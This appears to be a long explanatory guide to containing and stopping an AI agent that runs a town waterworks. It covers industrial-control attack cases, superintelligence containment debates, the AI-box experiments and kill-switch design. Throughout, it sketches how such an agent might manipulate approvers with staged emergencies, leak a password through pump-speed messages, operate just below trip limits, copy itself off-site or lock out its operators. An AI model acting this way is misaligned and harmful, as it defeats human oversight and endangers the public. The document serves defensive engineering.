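Leveson has little faith in calculated probabilities for systems that contain software. In every software-related accident she had investigated or read about over 30 years, someone had used such a calculation to argue that the accident couldn't happen. She prefers the approach of the US Navy's submarine safety programme, which accepts only evidence that people can verify by observation, measurement or test. The Navy lost a submarine every three years on average before the programme began in 1963, and lost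 none from the programme in the following 54 years. For the waterworks, this is an argument for trusting a float that somebody lifted by hand last month over one with a low calculated PFD, though the formula is still useful for deciding how often to test the float.

### The Ukrainian grid attack of 2015

In December 2015, attackers took over the control systems of Ukrainian electricity companies and opened breakers at substations, cutting off power to more than 225,000 people for several hours. Staff restored it by going to the substations and closing the breakers by hand. The Senate Committee on Energy and Natural Resources' *Securing Energy Infrastructure Act* (2019), a report on a bill of that name, concludes that the attack could well have been worse and notes that Ukraine relied more on manual technology than most American utilities did.

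The manual controls shortened the blackout but did not prevent it. A breaker is itself a safety device, and the attackers turned off the power by giving it an ordinary command to open. The companies recovered faster because they had equipment that people could operate on site and crews who knew how to operate it. A utility can lose those crews while it still has the equipment.

### Triton, 2017

In 2017, intruders at an industrial site in the Middle East used Triton, malware written to attack a safety instrumented system, against Triconex safety controllers made by Schneider Electric. Miller, Brubaker and colleagues (2019), from the security firm FireEye, report in *TRITON Actor TTP Profile, Custom Attack Tools, Detections, and ATT&CK Mapping* that the attackers manipulated the safety systems and accidentally shut down the process. By the time of that report, the researchers had found the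 same attacker inside a second facility.

Schneider attributed the attack to the customer's mistakes. According to Control Global's *First cyber attack on unguarded SIS reported*, the company said the customer had connected the safety system to a buffer zone on its business network, and that somebody had left the physical key on the controller in program mode. Schneider had an obvious interest in this account, but Automation World's *Cyber Attack Hits Safety System in Critical Infrastructure* reports that the security firm Dragos also found the key in program mode and the safety system connected to the operations network. Schneider also disclosed that the attackers had used a previously unknown flaw in the controller itself, according to Dark Reading's *Schneider Electric*.

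These controllers keep working if one of three redundant parts fails. This redundancy protects well against random faults and gives the controllers a low PFD, but it does very little against malware that changes the program, because the malware can change it in all three parts. Evgeny Goncharov of Kaspersky ICS CERT (2017), the industrial-security team of a Russian antivirus company, said that engineers very often confuse functional safety with cyber-security and expect safety instrumented systems to stop attacks.

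Most of the remedies were simple. Schneider told customers to isolate the safety network and to remove the key and lock it away. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security added that operators' screens should show an alarm whenever a controller is in program mode, and that laptops used on other networks should be cleaned before joining the safety network. The waterworks should do all of this. It should also deny the agent's account even read access to the program engineers use to configure the safety controller, since an agent that can read the trip settings can learn to operate just below them.

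### Starting from the worst result

The US government's Idaho National Laboratory developed a method called consequence-driven, cyber-informed engineering, which assumes that a skilled attacker will get into the network. Engineers first identify the few physical outcomes the organisation couldn't tolerate. They then trace the equipment and information involved in each one, work out the steps an attacker would have to take to cause it, and change the plant so that those steps no longer cause it.

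At the waterworks, the method might start with a chlorine overdose that reaches the whole town. To cause it, an attacker or a faulty agent would have to raise the pump's output, keep it high for hours and get past the analysers. A better password would make the first step harder, but a smaller pump makes the overdose impossible at normal flow. A chemical tank that holds only one day's supply limits how long an overdose could last at low flow. Engineers prefer the pump and the tank because neither depends on predicting how somebody might break in.

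The laboratory showed the need for this in a 2007 test, when its researchers wrecked a large diesel generator by opening and closing a breaker at the wrong moments. The equipment normally accepts each of these commands, and only their timing caused the damage.

### Analog backups in American law

The Ukrainian attack also gave American senators an argument for a bill they had first introduced in 2016. Congress passed a version of it in December 2019 as section 5726 of a defence act. The section, in the U.S. Code's *Title 6—Domestic Security*, required the Department of Energy to set up a two-year pilot programme in the national laboratories with energy companies that volunteered. One of the programme's tasks was to evaluate ways to isolate and defend the most critical control systems, including "analog and nondigital control systems", purpose-built control systems and physical controls. The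 section authorised $10 million for the pilot and $1.5 million for a working group and reports, but gave no agency new power to regulate.

The working group became a task force, and SEI ETF (2024), a document from its work on network design, repeats the charter's reference to analog systems. The department's cyber-security office, CESER (2022), listed the task force's main results: 20 new categories of vulnerability in industrial control systems, a reference design for networks, a searchable table of more than 75 standards and a national strategy for cyber-informed engineering. None of these is an analog device, and the act did not require any utility to install one.

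The engineering strategy has outlasted the pilot, and CESER still includes cyber-informed engineering in its plan for 2026 to 2030. *Cyber-Informed Engineering (CIE) Guide for States* (Culler, Lampe and colleagues, 2025) gives state officials a rubric for scoring grant applications and tools for assessing impact. A state funding a new treatment plant could use its grants to encourage relief valves and hard-wired trips without a new law. But a small utility that wants analog protection today still has to decide for itself and find the money.

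### Is old equipment safer?

Old equipment has a good reputation partly because people think of springs and floats, which are more secure than old software. A control-room computer from 2003 may run an operating system whose maker stopped fixing its flaws years ago, and an agent that finds it on the network may be able to take it over easily.

A long record of use is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. Parts of the Therac-25's software came from earlier machines. Leveson and Turner warn against assuming that reused software is safe because it has been used extensively, since safety is a property of the whole system, not just the software. The waterworks' old pump program may have run for 20 years without trouble because an operator corrected its mistakes every morning. If the agent replaced that operator, the record is little help in predicting how the program would run without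 one.

Older protections also become harder to maintain as manufacturers stop making parts and the technicians who can adjust a governor retire. A utility that can't repair an old relay may bypass it with a wire as a temporary fix, then leave the wire there for years.

Engineers who favour older protections usually say they want devices of any age that are simple enough to check completely, independent of the controller they limit, and impossible to rewrite remotely. Old devices often have these properties because their makers had no cheap computers to put in them, but new devices can have them too.

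| Equipment | Old | Simple | Independent of the agent's controller | Remotely writable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relief valve from 1975 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| New float switch, wired to the inlet valve | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Control-room computer from 2003 on the plant network | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| New safety controller with its own sensors and a key that disconnects the writing circuit | No | Fairly | Yes | No |
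| The same controller on the plant network, with an ordinary key left in program mode | No | Fairly | Only partly | Yes |

This reply deals well with unpatched software and scarce parts, since the utility can buy new float switches and keep spares. It works less well against harm within the permitted limits. The agent could keep the chlorine just above its minimum for months, which leaves little in reserve if a broken pipe lets dirty water in. It could also wear out the pumps by repeatedly changing their speed within the limits. Engineers can add devices for some of these cases, such as a timer that limits how often a pump may start. They can also tighten the limits, but that causes more false trips, and staff who tire of them tend to disable the device. Slow harm mostly needs other methods, such as having staff test water samples by hand in a laboratory the agent can't reach.

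People can also bypass a mechanical limit that software cannot change. For example, the agent might report that the float switch is faulty and that bypassing it will prevent a water shortage in the town, and it might be correct. The utility should require two people to approve any bypass of a protective device, have one of them inspect the device in person, and set a date for restoring it. Neither of them should rely on the agent's readings, since CISA and ASD's ACSC advise training staff to check an AI system's output with other sensors and their own senses.

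These devices protect only the machinery they are attached to. If the agent copied itself to a computer outside the plant, the float switch would still protect the tank, but not the owner of that computer.

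## Judge whether isolation would hold against a more capable system

A float switch works equally well however capable the agent is, but firewalls, passwords and staff are easier for a more capable agent to get past. The agent that runs the waterworks today may be unable to find a flaw in the proxy that guards its internet connection. But the utility will eventually replace its model, and the new one may find the flaw within hours.

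Most of the debate about whether isolation would hold concerns artificial superintelligence (ASI), a hypothetical AI that far surpasses the best human minds in nearly every field. A town is unlikely to use ASI to set its pump speeds, but the extreme case is still useful because a barrier that would hold against ASI should hold against anything weaker.

### Limits that intelligence does not remove

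Vermeer and Heitzenrater summarise their 2025 report for RAND, an American research institute, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable Against an Artificial Superintelligent Agent?* They hypothesise that even artificial superintelligence must obey the limits of computation, information and physics, so engineers can build defences on those limits. They don't expect perfect containment, but they want safeguards that "deny, delay, and expose" a hostile system's actions so that people have time to respond.

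Modern encryption shows why the idea is attractive. A 256-bit key has 2²⁵⁶ possible values. Just counting through them would take more energy than the Sun gives off in 10²⁰ years, even if an ordinary computer ran in the cold of outer space and used the least energy that physics allows for each step. Greater intelligence would not reduce that energy, so a more intelligent attacker would have to steal the key or find a flaw in the encryption method.

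Vermeer and Heitzenrater illustrate their approach with Alice and Bob, who exchange a message that an AI called AIvan tries to read. At first AIvan can only find keys stored where it can reach them, so Alice and Bob move their keys offline. As its assumed abilities grow, they add Faraday shielding, a metal enclosure that blocks the faint radio signals a computer gives off, and adopt post-quantum algorithms, which are designed to resist quantum computers. In the last stage AIvan can invent new physics, and Alice and Bob switch to a one-time pad.

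A one-time pad is a random key as long as the message, which the two sides use once and destroy. Number the letters from A = 0 to Z = 25, and let Alice add the key to the message letter by letter, starting again from A after Z:

LOWER + XQKBD = IEGFU

AIvan intercepts IEGFU. The key XQKBD decrypts it to LOWER, but the key REYNQ would decrypt it to RAISE, and every other five-letter word also has a key that would produce it. All keys are equally likely, so AIvan knows no more about the content than before. More computing power or new physics doesn't help, because the intercepted letters don't contain the answer.

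The pad keeps a message secret but doesn't protect it from tampering, which matters more at a waterworks. If AIvan guesses that the message is LOWER, it can replace IEGFU with OQSTH, and Bob will read RAISE. Alice and Bob can prevent this by adding a short authentication code made with extra random key, which an attacker could forge only by a lucky guess. But they still have to deliver the keys by hand, and both of them know what the message says.

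### What critics say about the limits

Critics respond that they see no reason to expect these safeguards to hold against ASI, since people have already beaten several of them. Stuxnet crossed an air gap, and an employee can carry a laptop out of a Faraday cage.

This is a strong objection to relying on safeguards as organisations actually use them, but it doesn't refute the limits themselves. The makers of Stuxnet broke no law of physics. Similarly, American codebreakers read some Soviet messages from the 1940s because the people who printed the Soviet one-time pads had duplicated some pages. The proof that one-time pads are secure still held, because it assumes that no page is used twice.

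Another objection, from *10 quick takes about AGI*, is that complexity theory has no practical bearing on how capable an AI could be. The theory studies how much computation problems require, but its results mostly concern methods that solve every case of a problem exactly, and an attacker needs to solve only the case at hand. *Complexity no Bar to AI* adds that an AI can use extra resources, and that small advantages in intelligence may bring disproportionate gains. A limit therefore helps the defender only if the attacker has no easier way around it. Cryptographers try to ensure this by choosing keys at random, but nobody can ensure it for a control program that was written years ago.

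Physics also limits prediction. AI Impacts' *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* explains that in a chaotic system, tiny uncertainties grow until the forecast is useless, however intelligent the forecaster is. If errors double every day, measurements a thousand times more accurate extend the forecast by only about ten days. So an ASI could not plan a town's next year in detail. But it might not need to, because an attacker who can watch events and adjust doesn't have to predict them.

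The narrow channel at the waterworks is a good test of both positions because its limit on information makes one kind of escape practically impossible but barely slows another. The limits on change leave at most 55 choices for each 15-minute message, or about 5.8 bits. At that rate, the agent would need about four million years to send out a 100-gigabyte copy of itself. But a random 12-character password is about 72 bits, which fits into 13 messages, so the agent could send it in little more than three hours if someone outside could see the pump speeds and knew the code.

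### The proof that containment is incomputable

Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021), in *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, offer what looks like a much stronger argument for pessimism. They prove that no program can decide, for every program and every input, whether running it will harm people. The proof uses the halting problem, the task of predicting whether a given program will ever finish, which Turing showed that no program can solve in every case:

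1. Suppose that a checker called Harm exists. It takes any program R and input D, always finishes, and correctly reports whether running R on D will harm people.
2. Take any program T and any input I. Write a new program, HaltHarm, that runs T on I in isolation and then, if T finishes, does something harmful.
3. HaltHarm causes harm if T finishes. If T runs for ever, HaltHarm never reaches the harmful step.
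4. Give HaltHarm to the checker without running it. The answer reveals whether T finishes.
5. The checker would therefore solve the halting problem for every T and I. That is impossible, so the checker cannot exist.

The proof is sound, but the conclusion depends on what "contain" means. Alfonseca and colleagues call a machine containable if some control strategy stops it whenever there is reason to predict harm and lets it act otherwise. A locked room with no wires doesn't count as containment under this definition, because it also stops harmless actions. The theorem rules out only a perfect judge of arbitrary programs, and the utility doesn't need one here, just as it didn't need one to check scripts. Even *On Controllability of AI* (2020), which describes powerful AI systems as uncontainable, notes that the proof holds "only for arbitrary programs".

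It also doesn't rule out answers about particular programs. Alfonseca and colleagues compare containment with the "busy beaver" problem, which asks how much a program with a given number of internal states can write before it halts. No method solves this for every size. When they wrote, the behaviour of about 40 five-state programs was still unknown. An online collaboration settled the five-state case in 2024. The six-state case remains unsolved, so the comparison also supports Alfonseca and colleagues. Checking gets harder without limit as programs grow, and an AI model is far larger than a busy beaver.

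Nobody at the waterworks has to check the model, because the limits on dose and speed hold whatever program chooses the numbers. Alfonseca and colleagues accept that formal verification works for highly restricted programs and inputs, such as those that schedule trains. They reject it for ASI because people would want ASI to work on epidemics, poverty and climate change, which requires broad access to the world. Their argument is reasonable, but it rests on a prediction about what people will demand, not a proof, and it doesn't apply to a utility that needs only two numbers from its model.

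Young's *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* draws a more practical conclusion from similar difficulties. It argues that any specification of "harm" is bound to be incomplete, and proposes safety limits that physical devices enforce independently of software. The undersized dosing pump is one such limit. But neither the pump nor the channel restrains the plant's workers, and the agent may be able to act through those workers.

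### The AI-box experiments

In 2002 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI risk, set out to show that a person guarding an isolated AI might be talked into releasing it. He played the AI, and a volunteer who was sure they could refuse played the gatekeeper. They exchanged typed messages for at least two hours. The gatekeeper could win by saying no until the time ran out, and the AI player could not offer real money or favours. The gatekeepers in the first two games let the AI out. Yudkowsky later played three more games for higher stakes, won one, lost two and stopped. The players kept the conversations secret.

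Three wins in five games show that text alone can sometimes change the mind of someone who expected to hold out, but they are weak evidence of how often it does. A standard 95% confidence interval for the win rate would run from about 15% to 95% even if the volunteers had been a random sample, which they were not. Without transcripts, nobody can tell whether the winning arguments would work on a plant operator. A gatekeeper in a game also knows that no real AI will get out, which might make it easier to give in, or easier to refuse because the arguments seem unreal.

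Yudkowsky's two losses also matter because they fit Vermeer and Heitzenrater's view that persuasion is uncertain and exposes the AI to detection. But Yudkowsky was one man with a couple of hours. ASI might argue better, and the waterworks agent has months of shift notes it can use to learn what worries each operator.

Alfonseca and colleagues mention a proposal to reduce this danger by letting a confined AI answer only yes or no. The two-number channel limits the agent's output in a similar way, but the separate screen on which the agent explains itself does not. A utility that expects a much more capable model should consider removing that screen.

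### How much three approvals are worth

Suppose the agent asks for a direct connection to the valve controllers, and the utility requires three members of staff to agree. If each would agree to this wrongful request with probability 0.2, independently of the others, all three agree with probability

0.2³ = 0.008

or 0.8%. That sounds safe until the agent asks again. If nobody notices the failures and the odds stay the same, the chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts is

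1 − (1 − 0.008)¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99.97%

The agent would have a 50% chance of succeeding at least once by the 87th attempt. Requiring five people instead of three would still leave a 27% chance over 1,000 attempts.

Detection changes the result far more than extra approvers do. Let s be the chance that an attempt succeeds and d the chance that someone reports a failed one. If the utility stops the agent at the first report, the chance that the agent ever succeeds is

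s / (s + (1 − s)d)

With three independent approvers, this is 45% if staff report one failure in 100, 7.5% if they report one in 10, and 1.6% if they report half. An operator who refuses a request may not report it, thinking it was reasonable but badly timed. The approval system should therefore automatically send every refused request to someone outside the control room.

Three people who read the same screen don't make three independent decisions. Suppose each person has a 0.8 chance of agreeing on the one night in ten when there is a real or faked emergency, and about a 0.13 chance on other nights. The average is still 0.2, but all three now agree in 5.3% of attempts. In the worst case, they all believe the screen, and the second and third approvals add no protection.

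| How the three decide | Success in one attempt | Eventual success if staff report 10% of failures |
|---|---|---|
| Independently | 0.8% | 7.5% |
| With an emergency on one night in ten | 5.3% | 36% |
| All from the same false screen | 20% | 71% |

The middle row assumes that the agent makes its attempts on random nights. An agent that waits for an emergency succeeds on its first attempt 51% of the time. One of the approvers should therefore be away from the plant, with separate readings and not under the same pressure.

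Rotating the approvers can help or hurt. If an operator's chance of agreeing grows from 0.05 to 0.4 over months of working with the agent, three new operators all agree in about 0.01% of attempts and three experienced ones in 6.4%, so rotation clearly helps. But if one person in five would always agree and the other four never would, a fixed group of three has a 0.8% chance of consisting entirely of people who agree, and that chance stays the same even after 1,000 requests. If a new group from a large workforce answers each request, the agent will almost certainly get a group in which all three agree eventually. The utility can't know which case is closer to the truth, but it could limit the risk in both by changing approvers every few months and allowing only one such request a month. This would keep the yearly risk in the original example to about 9%.

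Vermeer and Heitzenrater also suggest shared-secret schemes, in which software splits a key among several people. To require any three people out of five, the software hides the key as the height at which a random parabola crosses the vertical axis and gives each person a different point on the curve. Three points determine the parabola, but two leave every height possible, so two people who combine their points learn nothing about the key. The scheme still works when somebody is away, but the agent can now get the key by succeeding with any three of the five. If its chance of success with each person is 0.2, it gets the key in 5.8% of attempts, about seven times as often as when it needs three named people.

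These probabilities are invented. A more capable system would probably raise the chance of agreement and lower the chance of a report, because people who have been manipulated well don't think there is anything worth reporting. That is a reason to make some requests impossible to grant quickly, no matter who agrees to them. For example, if a direct connection requires a contractor to lay a cable next week, the staff have several days to reconsider.

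### Where the two sides part

Much of the dispute is about how fast AI will improve. Critics note that rebuilding and retesting defences can take years, while AI may improve much faster. RAND's *Planning and Preparedness* acknowledges that people must develop the necessary tools long before a crisis, but it is less clear when to start. RAND's *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* finds no clear consensus on which capabilities could lead to loss of control or how safeguards would interact with them. Engineers can test each barrier against every new generation of models if progress is slow, but if it is fast, they may still be testing against one model when its successor arrives.

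The two sides also make different assumptions about how many attempts the attacker will make. Vermeer and Heitzenrater's case is strongest when each attempt uses up some of the attacker's resources and risks exposure, judging by the arithmetic of approvals. Critics tend to picture a system that can make many attempts unseen, or one that waits until it is confident its first attempt will succeed.

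The widest gap concerns how much people have to protect. The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If each had a 99.9% chance of withstanding an attack, about 50 would still fail, and power stations, laboratories and weapons would need protection too. Unlike confining a single AI, hardening all these systems would also protect against criminals and against models whose owners removed the safeguards. But it would need money and agreement that nobody has yet secured.

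*Option control* means limiting what an AI can do, regardless of what it wants. An essay on the subject discusses the bleaker hypothesis that only another superintelligent agent could stop a superintelligent agent from gaining a decisive advantage over everyone else. If that is true, stronger isolation will not be enough. The hypothesis is hard to test before such systems exist, and it concerns agents with many ways to act in the world.

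The waterworks has a much smaller problem. If no other route exists, its channel and mechanical limits would probably keep even a very capable agent from poisoning the town through the pumps. The evidence doesn't support similar confidence that the agent could never get a message out or win over a member of staff. The utility can mostly hope to delay and expose such attempts, which helps little unless the engineer who sees a suspicious request can halt the agent before it tries again.

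## Design the stop

An engineer has to decide what state a system should end in before choosing how to stop it. Cutting the power makes a saw safe within seconds. But an aircraft in flight has to be flown to a runway before it is safe, and switching off an electricity grid causes the blackout its operators work to prevent.

The waterworks needs two safe states. In a *handover*, the agent loses its connection to the plant, and the conventional automation runs the pumps and sets the dose. Residents notice no change, but the utility pays a little more for power and chemicals. A *plant shutdown* is for when the automation has failed too, or when the water is bad and nobody can explain why. The dosing pump and the large pumps stop, the inlet closes, and the hilltop tank supplies the town. If the tank holds 1,400 cubic metres and is half full, and the town uses 100 cubic metres an hour, a plant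 shutdown is safe for seven hours. After that the mains lose pressure, so the utility needs a plan for longer shutdowns before it builds this stop.

### Three ways to stop

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three categories of stop. *Stop Categories*, from the manual of the robot maker Universal Robots, describes them. Each has a rough counterpart for an AI agent.

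| Category | What happens to the machine | Counterpart for an AI agent | Main drawback for the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power at once | The server kills the agent's processes, whatever they are doing | Half-finished jobs, and the loss of working memory that investigators may need |
| 1 | It comes to a controlled halt, then loses power | The harness refuses new tool calls, something else takes over the work, and then the processes end | The orderly part depends on software that still works |
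| 2 | It comes to a controlled halt and keeps its power | The agent can send no commands, but the model stays on so that an engineer can question it or resume | A running agent can still find another way to act |

For an emergency stop, the standard allows only categories 0 and 1, because a machine that still has power can move again. Category 2 suits a pause, for example when staff suspect a problem with a sensor rather than the agent.

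One stop can combine categories. In a plant shutdown, the dosing pump can lose power at once, but the large pumps should slow down first to avoid a pressure surge. Any category 1 stop needs a timer that cuts the power after, say, 30 seconds, even if the orderly shutdown hasn't finished. Otherwise a program that hangs during the shutdown will never stop.

Machine builders treat the emergency stop as a backup, so even a good stop button doesn't replace relief valves and trips. Motor Control Warehouse's *Implementing Emergency Stop Systems*, a supplier's guide, calls the emergency stop a "complementary protective measure".

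### Where a stop can act, and what it leaves running

A motor without power does nothing more, but an agent without a process may have left work behind on other machines.

| Where the stop acts | What it ends | What it can leave running |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's process | The loop that prompts the model and carries out tool calls | Scripts it started, jobs it scheduled, work it passed to other agents |
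| Its credentials | New requests that need the credential | Open sessions, other credentials made from this one, jobs that another system has accepted |
| Its network access | Messages to other machines | Everything on its own computer, and earlier work on others |
| The model service | New output from the model | Scripts and schedules, which need no model |
| The computers' power | Everything on those computers | Jobs and copies elsewhere, and the last settings in the plant's controllers |
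| The machinery's actuators | The physical effect | The agent, with all its access to data and networks |

Killing the process is one of the least reliable ways to stop a system, though it is the obvious choice. *Stop Means Stop* (Khan, 2026) tested six widely used frameworks, the ready-made software developers use to build harnesses. The small test programs used no AI model and recorded whether an action took effect before or after a stop. In all six, an action could still take effect after the framework had reported the run as cancelled. In most of them, this happened because the tool was running on a separate thread that the cancellation didn't reach.

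The approval step failed too. Five of the frameworks can pause before an action until a person approves it, but in all five, another action in the same step went ahead during the pause. If that other action was a refund, refusing approval came too late to stop it. This happened in 215 of 1,200 runs when Khan had real models drive unmodified frameworks. He had written the tasks to make it possible, so the figure isn't a rate for ordinary use, but it shows that "cancelled" on a screen can be false.

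Khan's remedy is a gate he designed to sit outside the framework, which every action must pass through. It added about a millisecond to each write in his tests, and it works only if no action can go around it. The narrow channel at the waterworks is a gate of this kind.

Revoking credentials affects more of a system than killing a process does. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes a scheme in which revoking one credential invalidates every credential derived from it, including those of sub-agents. It also mentions Nvidia's OpenShell, sandbox software for agents that issues new credentials and invalidates the old ones whenever a sandbox restarts. But a system that has already accepted a job may never check the credential again. In an example from Zhu and Wang's *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (2026), a controller receives confirmation of a cancellation, revokes the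 token and detects that the process has exited, but a message queued on another machine later takes effect. Their system can report that work has stopped, that it hasn't, or that the outcome is unknown. It never treats the lack of a response as success, which is a sensible rule for operators too.

According to Gulf News, the NCSC said in its August advice that emergency controls may need to cut the links between agents and the infrastructure that runs their models, as well as stop the agents' own processes.

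A stop therefore has to act in several places, and the order matters. Lu (2026), in *Safe AI Evaluation*, writes about test environments for AI models, but two of the rules there suit a waterworks. If a service has to continue, a trusted replacement must take over before the agent stops. And if a program will start some task when it no longer hears from the agent, the stop must disable that task first, or stopping the agent will set it off. For a handover, the order could be:

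1. The controllers switch to conventional automation and discard the agent's last settings.
2. A relay breaks the channel from the agent zone.
3. The server disables everything on the agent's schedule.
4. The server revokes the agent's credentials and ends or freezes its processes.
5. A separate program checks from outside for running processes, waiting jobs and working logins.

The first two steps take about a second and don't wait for the others. The third is easy to forget with a self-adapting system. If an engineer kills the agent on a Saturday and leaves the schedule alone, the training program may still run on Sunday night, and a version with the same fault may start on Monday. Lu also wants a record of every job an agent starts or delegates, kept where the agent can't edit it. Without a complete record, making sure the right jobs end may require interrupting unrelated work.

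### A path, power supply and authority of its own

The Washington Examiner's *An ‘AI kill switch’ won’t stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026) opens with an imagined AI that has changed the passwords on its servers and locked out the people trying to stop it. The people and the AI depended on the same passwords, which is an ordinary design mistake, although the article treats the scenario as science fiction.

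A stop needs its own path to the machinery. A stop command that travels over the agent's network will fail if the network is overloaded or misconfigured, or if the agent controls it. At the waterworks, a pair of wires can run from the button to a relay in the control zone, and the relay can break the line that carries the agent's two numbers.

The stop also needs to work when the power fails. Engineers can wire the button like the float switch's trip, so that a cut wire or a lost supply also breaks the line. The conventional automation needs a battery so that it can take over during a power cut.

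Authority means the stop works without permission from the agent, from any account the agent can use, or from the vendor's server. Asking the agent to stop doesn't count. Homeland Security News Wire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* points out that an instruction to stop is of little use if the AI can keep using its tools.

### Button or heartbeat

A stop button works only if somebody notices the trouble, decides to act and reaches the button. With a heartbeat, a monitor outside the agent sends a short permission message at regular intervals, and the gate passes the agent's commands only until the latest permission expires. If the monitor crashes or a cable breaks, the permission expires and the plant switches away from the agent without anyone having to act.

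The price is false stops. Suppose the monitor sends permission every 2 seconds and the gate closes after 10 seconds without it, so that five messages in a row have to go missing. The monitor sends about 15.8 million messages a year. If the link loses a fraction p of them at random, the expected number of false stops a year is

15,800,000 × (1 − p) × p⁵

False stops happen about once in 640 years if 1% of messages are lost, and 142 times a year if 10% are lost. Real links also lose messages in bursts, and a network switch that takes 30 seconds to restart will cause a false stop every time. A 60-second limit would prevent that false stop but let a faulty agent run for another 50 seconds.

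A heartbeat that a timer sends regardless of what is happening shows only that the timer works. The monitor should send permission only after it has compared fresh readings with their limits and confirmed that logging still works. Each message needs a signature and a number that never repeats, or the agent could record one and play it back. The gate must also check for permission itself. In Khan's test of Temporal, a system for running long jobs, a job that regularly reported in learned that it had been cancelled and took no action, but an otherwise identical job that didn't report in completed its action after the cancellation. This method of cancellation relies on the job's cooperation, so it isn't a hard stop.

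The channel's existing one-hour timer covers an agent that has gone silent. The permission signal, sent from the monitor to the agent, is for an agent that is still running but that the monitor no longer trusts.

A slower version uses expiring credentials. In IT Brew's *Why an AI ‘kill switch’ is complicated*, Jim Sherlock of the security company ProCircular recommends them so that agents "don't operate in perpetuity". The utility could have an operator renew the agent's login at the start of each shift. Asking every ten minutes would be worse, because people soon approve frequent requests without looking. The plant should have the shift renewal, the automatic heartbeat and the button, since they cover different failures.

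### How much happens before the stop

If n agents each act once every τ seconds, the number of actions before a stop takes effect is

N = (n / τ) × (t_detect + t_decide + t_carry out)

Fifty agents that each act every 2 seconds take 25 actions a second. If people need ten minutes to detect a problem, decide to stop the agents and carry out the stop, the agents take 15,000 actions in that time. If an automatic stop halts them after ten seconds, they take 250.

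| Response | Delay | Actions at 25 a second |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic cut | 10 seconds | 250 |
| People detect, decide and stop | 10 minutes | 15,000 |
| Staff have half an hour to dismiss an alert | 30 minutes | 45,000 |
| Nobody notices | 72 days | 156 million |

Gulf News describes an OpenAI rule that after one of the company's most severe monitoring alerts, the activity should pause unless responders show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. Pausing when responders are unsure is the right default, but fast agents can do a lot in half an hour.

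The last row shows how optimistic ten minutes can be. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, written by a co-founder of the security company Mitiga, notes that a false tip one of Anthropic's models sent to the Philadelphia police went undetected for 72 days. That was a single message, not a swarm of agents, but a stop button doesn't shorten the time it takes somebody to notice a problem.

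An automatic cutoff saves time by removing the human decision, so it works only for conditions that someone has defined in advance, such as a blocked connection attempt. A person has to judge conditions that are harder to define, such as an agent behaving oddly.

Slowing the agent down works as well as stopping it sooner, because N depends on the rate as much as on the delay. The waterworks agent can send one message every 15 minutes, so it can send at most one in ten minutes, and that message can move the dose by only 0.1 milligrams per litre. Moving the dose from its minimum to its maximum takes 12 messages and nearly three hours, so an operator who dislikes the trend has time to make a phone call before the dose reaches its maximum. The agent's internet connection has no such limit, and a program can send thousands of requests through a proxy in ten minutes. The fast automatic cut therefore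 matters more for the internet connection than for the connection to the pumps.

### What a stop does not recall

If an agent has sent a payment instruction to a bank, stopping the agent doesn't cancel the payment. Gulf News uses this example to argue that an emergency response has to include finding out which actions are pending, which are complete and which can still be reversed.

Designers can prepare for a stop in three ways. They can hold each action for a while before it becomes final, so that a stop during that time cancels it. They can put an expiry time on every command. And they can let the receiving system reject anything from a stopped agent, even if the message was sent before the stop. Zhu and Wang tried this last method in a small set of tests of their own design. An action scheduled earlier still took effect when they only cancelled the work or only withdrew its authority,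 but it failed when they also put a barrier at the receiving end.

At the waterworks, a controller keeps its last setting until something replaces it. If the agent last requested 2.00 milligrams per litre, the pump keeps dosing at that level after the agent has stopped. Under the channel's existing timer, this could last an hour, long enough to treat 144 cubic metres of water. A handover therefore begins by discarding the agent's settings. Staff may still have to flush water already in the pipes.

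### Knight Capital, 2012

Knight Capital was an American brokerage that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. On 1 August 2012 its automated order router malfunctioned, and the firm had no adequate way to stop it. The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), a US Securities and Exchange Commission order that Knight accepted without admitting or denying its findings.

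In late July, a technician copied new code to seven of the router's eight servers and missed the eighth. That server still held an old function, unused since 2003, which no longer detected when an order was complete. The new software reused the switch that had once turned on this function. When the market opened, 212 customer orders reached the eighth server, and it kept sending trades for each of them.

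In about 45 minutes the router made 4 million trades in 154 stocks, or roughly 1,500 a second. It left Knight holding $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and owing $3.15 billion of others. The firm lost more than $460 million, about $10 million a minute. If the losses had built up evenly, stopping the router after ten seconds would have limited them to under $2 million.

Knight had several chances to stop sooner. An internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error before the market opened, but nobody had designed them as alerts or acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted shares had a limit of $2 million. At the average rate, the router would have passed that limit in about a second, but the limit wasn't connected to anything that could block an order. The screen that senior staff used to watch the firm's positions gave no automatic alarms, didn't display the limits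 and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight did have automatic shutdowns for some strategies in one of its trading groups, so the technology was available to it.

The staff then tried to repair the router while it was still trading. In one attempt, they removed the new code from the seven servers that had it, which activated the old function on those servers too and increased the losses. The SEC concluded that the technical staff had needed clear guidance on when to disconnect a faulty system from the market. Knight paid a $12 million penalty (SEC, 2013), much less than it had lost.

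The case is a strong argument for the waterworks to stop the system first and diagnose the problem afterwards. Engineers should still keep old versions ready, but restoring one is a repair, so they should attempt it only after the handover.

### The stop as a target and a cause of outages

An attacker can abuse a stop by triggering it to cause an outage, or by disabling it before doing something else. A stop can also cause an outage without an attacker. Gary Barlet of the security company Illumio warns in ITPro's *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* that a switch triggered too readily could cause disruption and economic harm.

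Mondaq's *Kill Switches In Artificial Intelligence* recounts that in 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend all foreign nationals' access to its Mythos and Fable models. Anthropic could not separate them from its American users, so it disabled the models for everyone. A utility whose agent ran on either model would have lost the agent without warning.

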